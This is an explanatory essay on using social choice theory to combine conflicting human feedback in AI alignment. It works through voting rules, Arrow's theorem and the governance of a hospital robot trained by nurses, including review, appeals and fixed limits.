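When people disagree about what the limits should be, somebody has to decide how to combine their views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should make this decision openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect the result to be fairer, more widely accepted, and more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something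 important. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the possible answers and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before training.

Developers who skip this step are already using a voting rule without having chosen it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the mathematics. Standard reward training treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true answer. Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks each answer y by its *Borda score*,

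$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y\succ y')\right]$$

which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Some developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice, which produces *Copeland's rule*, where an answer's rank depends on how many head-to-head contests it wins. A 51–49 split then counts as much as 99–1. Neither rule registers how much is at stake for each person, so a patient who might fall has the same weight as a visitor who finds the robot slow.

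The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The voters could be nurses deciding what the robot should do when it is behind a slow patient.

| Nurses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wait | Ask to pass | Detour |
| 4 | Wait | Detour | Ask to pass |
| 9 | Ask to pass | Detour | Wait |
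| 4 | Detour | Wait | Ask to pass |
| 2 | Detour | Ask to pass | Wait |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so the detour wins with 25 points, ahead of asking with 24 and waiting with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the detour, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its six votes to those nurses' second choices, so waiting wins 12–11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The nurses prefer waiting to asking by 12–11, asking to the detour by 13–10, and the detour to waiting by 15–8. These majorities form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest, waiting over asking, and asking wins.

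No cleverer rule removes this kind of difficulty altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, can meet four reasonable conditions. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options without regard to how people rank a third. In practice, voting rules usually give up the last condition.

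A majority vote on whether to forbid one act can't produce a cycle of preferences, because it has only two options, but a series of such votes can produce contradictory verdicts. Suppose one nurse thinks that Mr Hall is frail and that the robot must stay a metre away from frail patients. A second agrees that he is frail but rejects the rule, and a third accepts the rule but thinks he is sturdy. The nurses then decide by two votes to one that he is frail, that the rule stands, and that the robot may come closer to him than a metre. A robot that learns from reasons would receive all three verdicts and couldn't obey them together.

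People may also vote strategically. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she reports 3, the average is 5, but she can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. If the median is used instead, the result is 6 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But she also has no influence, which is a problem if only she noticed a danger in the answer.

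Near-duplicate options can also change the result. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its vote can split 26–26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Halpern and colleagues explain that reward training is also sensitive to near-duplicates, since language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

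The hospital first has to decide who votes. Patients are the ones who get hurt, but some are too young or too ill to answer and would need representatives. The hospital might also give a physiotherapist's vote extra weight on questions about falls, which would break the democratic norm that every vote counts equally.

### The case for a single trainer

A single trainer is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and this has advantages. Vote counting can't make her preferences circular, although she may still contradict herself from one week to the next. She can also act in the second before the robot hits a walking frame, when there is no time to convene a jury.

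She also knows things that a distant panel doesn't, such as which patient is deaf and won't hear the robot coming. STAR is designed to treat norms as specific to a team, and its designers give a city's driving customs as an example of what it could learn. The risk is that the robot could also learn the ward's bad habits.

Responsibility is also clearer with one trainer. If a constraint turns out to be harmful, the hospital knows whom to ask, whereas three people who voted can each blame the other two. But naming a trainer shouldn't excuse everybody else. Miller and colleagues argue that designers, buyers, trainers and whoever deploys a learning system all share responsibility for avoiding harm, and that failing to foresee the harm doesn't excuse them. A hospital that leaves one nurse to watch the robot for twelve hours bears some of the blame for what she misses.

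These advantages are strongest when deciding whether to stop the robot and weakest when deciding whether to make a rule permanent, which can wait a day. The hospital could let one nurse impose a temporary constraint at once and have others review it later. If everyone independently erred 10% of the time, letting a single reviewer lift the constraint would cut false prohibitions from 10% to 1% but raise missed violations from 10% to 19%. Requiring two reviewers to agree before lifting it would cut false prohibitions to 1.9% and raise missed violations only to 10.9%. The reviewers would look only at acts the nurse had objected to, so this would take much less time than having three people watch the robot.

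### Records, appeals and fixed limits

Reviewers need a record of who added each constraint, when, after which act and why. Overall agreement in the tweet study was 0.76, which counts as excellent by convention, and Abdulmumin and colleagues could find the decline it masked only because their software had logged who labelled what and when. With a similar log, a hospital could trace a cluster of odd constraints to the end of one nurse's night shifts, or delete every constraint added with a stolen password.

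As in the kidney study, the hospital could also occasionally show the nurse a recording she has already judged. If her answer has changed, somebody can ask her why before the robot learns from either judgement. Staged violations might keep her alert, but the evidence is mixed. In the search experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

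Staff reviews will still miss problems that staff don't encounter, so the people the robot affects need a way to appeal. Miller and colleagues suggest an appeal process for a social media service whose software withholds offensive posts. Developers would use the borderline cases to guide the software's learning. On the ward, appeals would be especially good at exposing false prohibitions, such as a refusal to pass porters, which the porters will notice even if the nurse never does.

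Finally, some limits should be out of the trainer's reach. Alkoby and colleagues note that their framework could include global norms that further restrict the available acts. The robot would then choose only from

$$A_{\text{allowed}}=A_{\text{hospital}}\cap A_{\text{trainer}}$$

where the first set contains the acts the hospital permits and the second those the trainer permits. She can narrow the robot's choices, but no amount of praise from her, or from somebody who has taken her button, can make it willing to shove a patient. The hospital needs its own procedure for changing these limits, since they can be wrong too.

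This arrangement protects patients from a trainer who permits too much, but not from one who forbids too much. A prejudiced nurse could punish the robot whenever it entered certain patients' rooms, until it stopped bringing them their medicines. To prevent that, the hospital would also have to set some duties that no trainer can remove, such as delivering medicines to every patient on the list.
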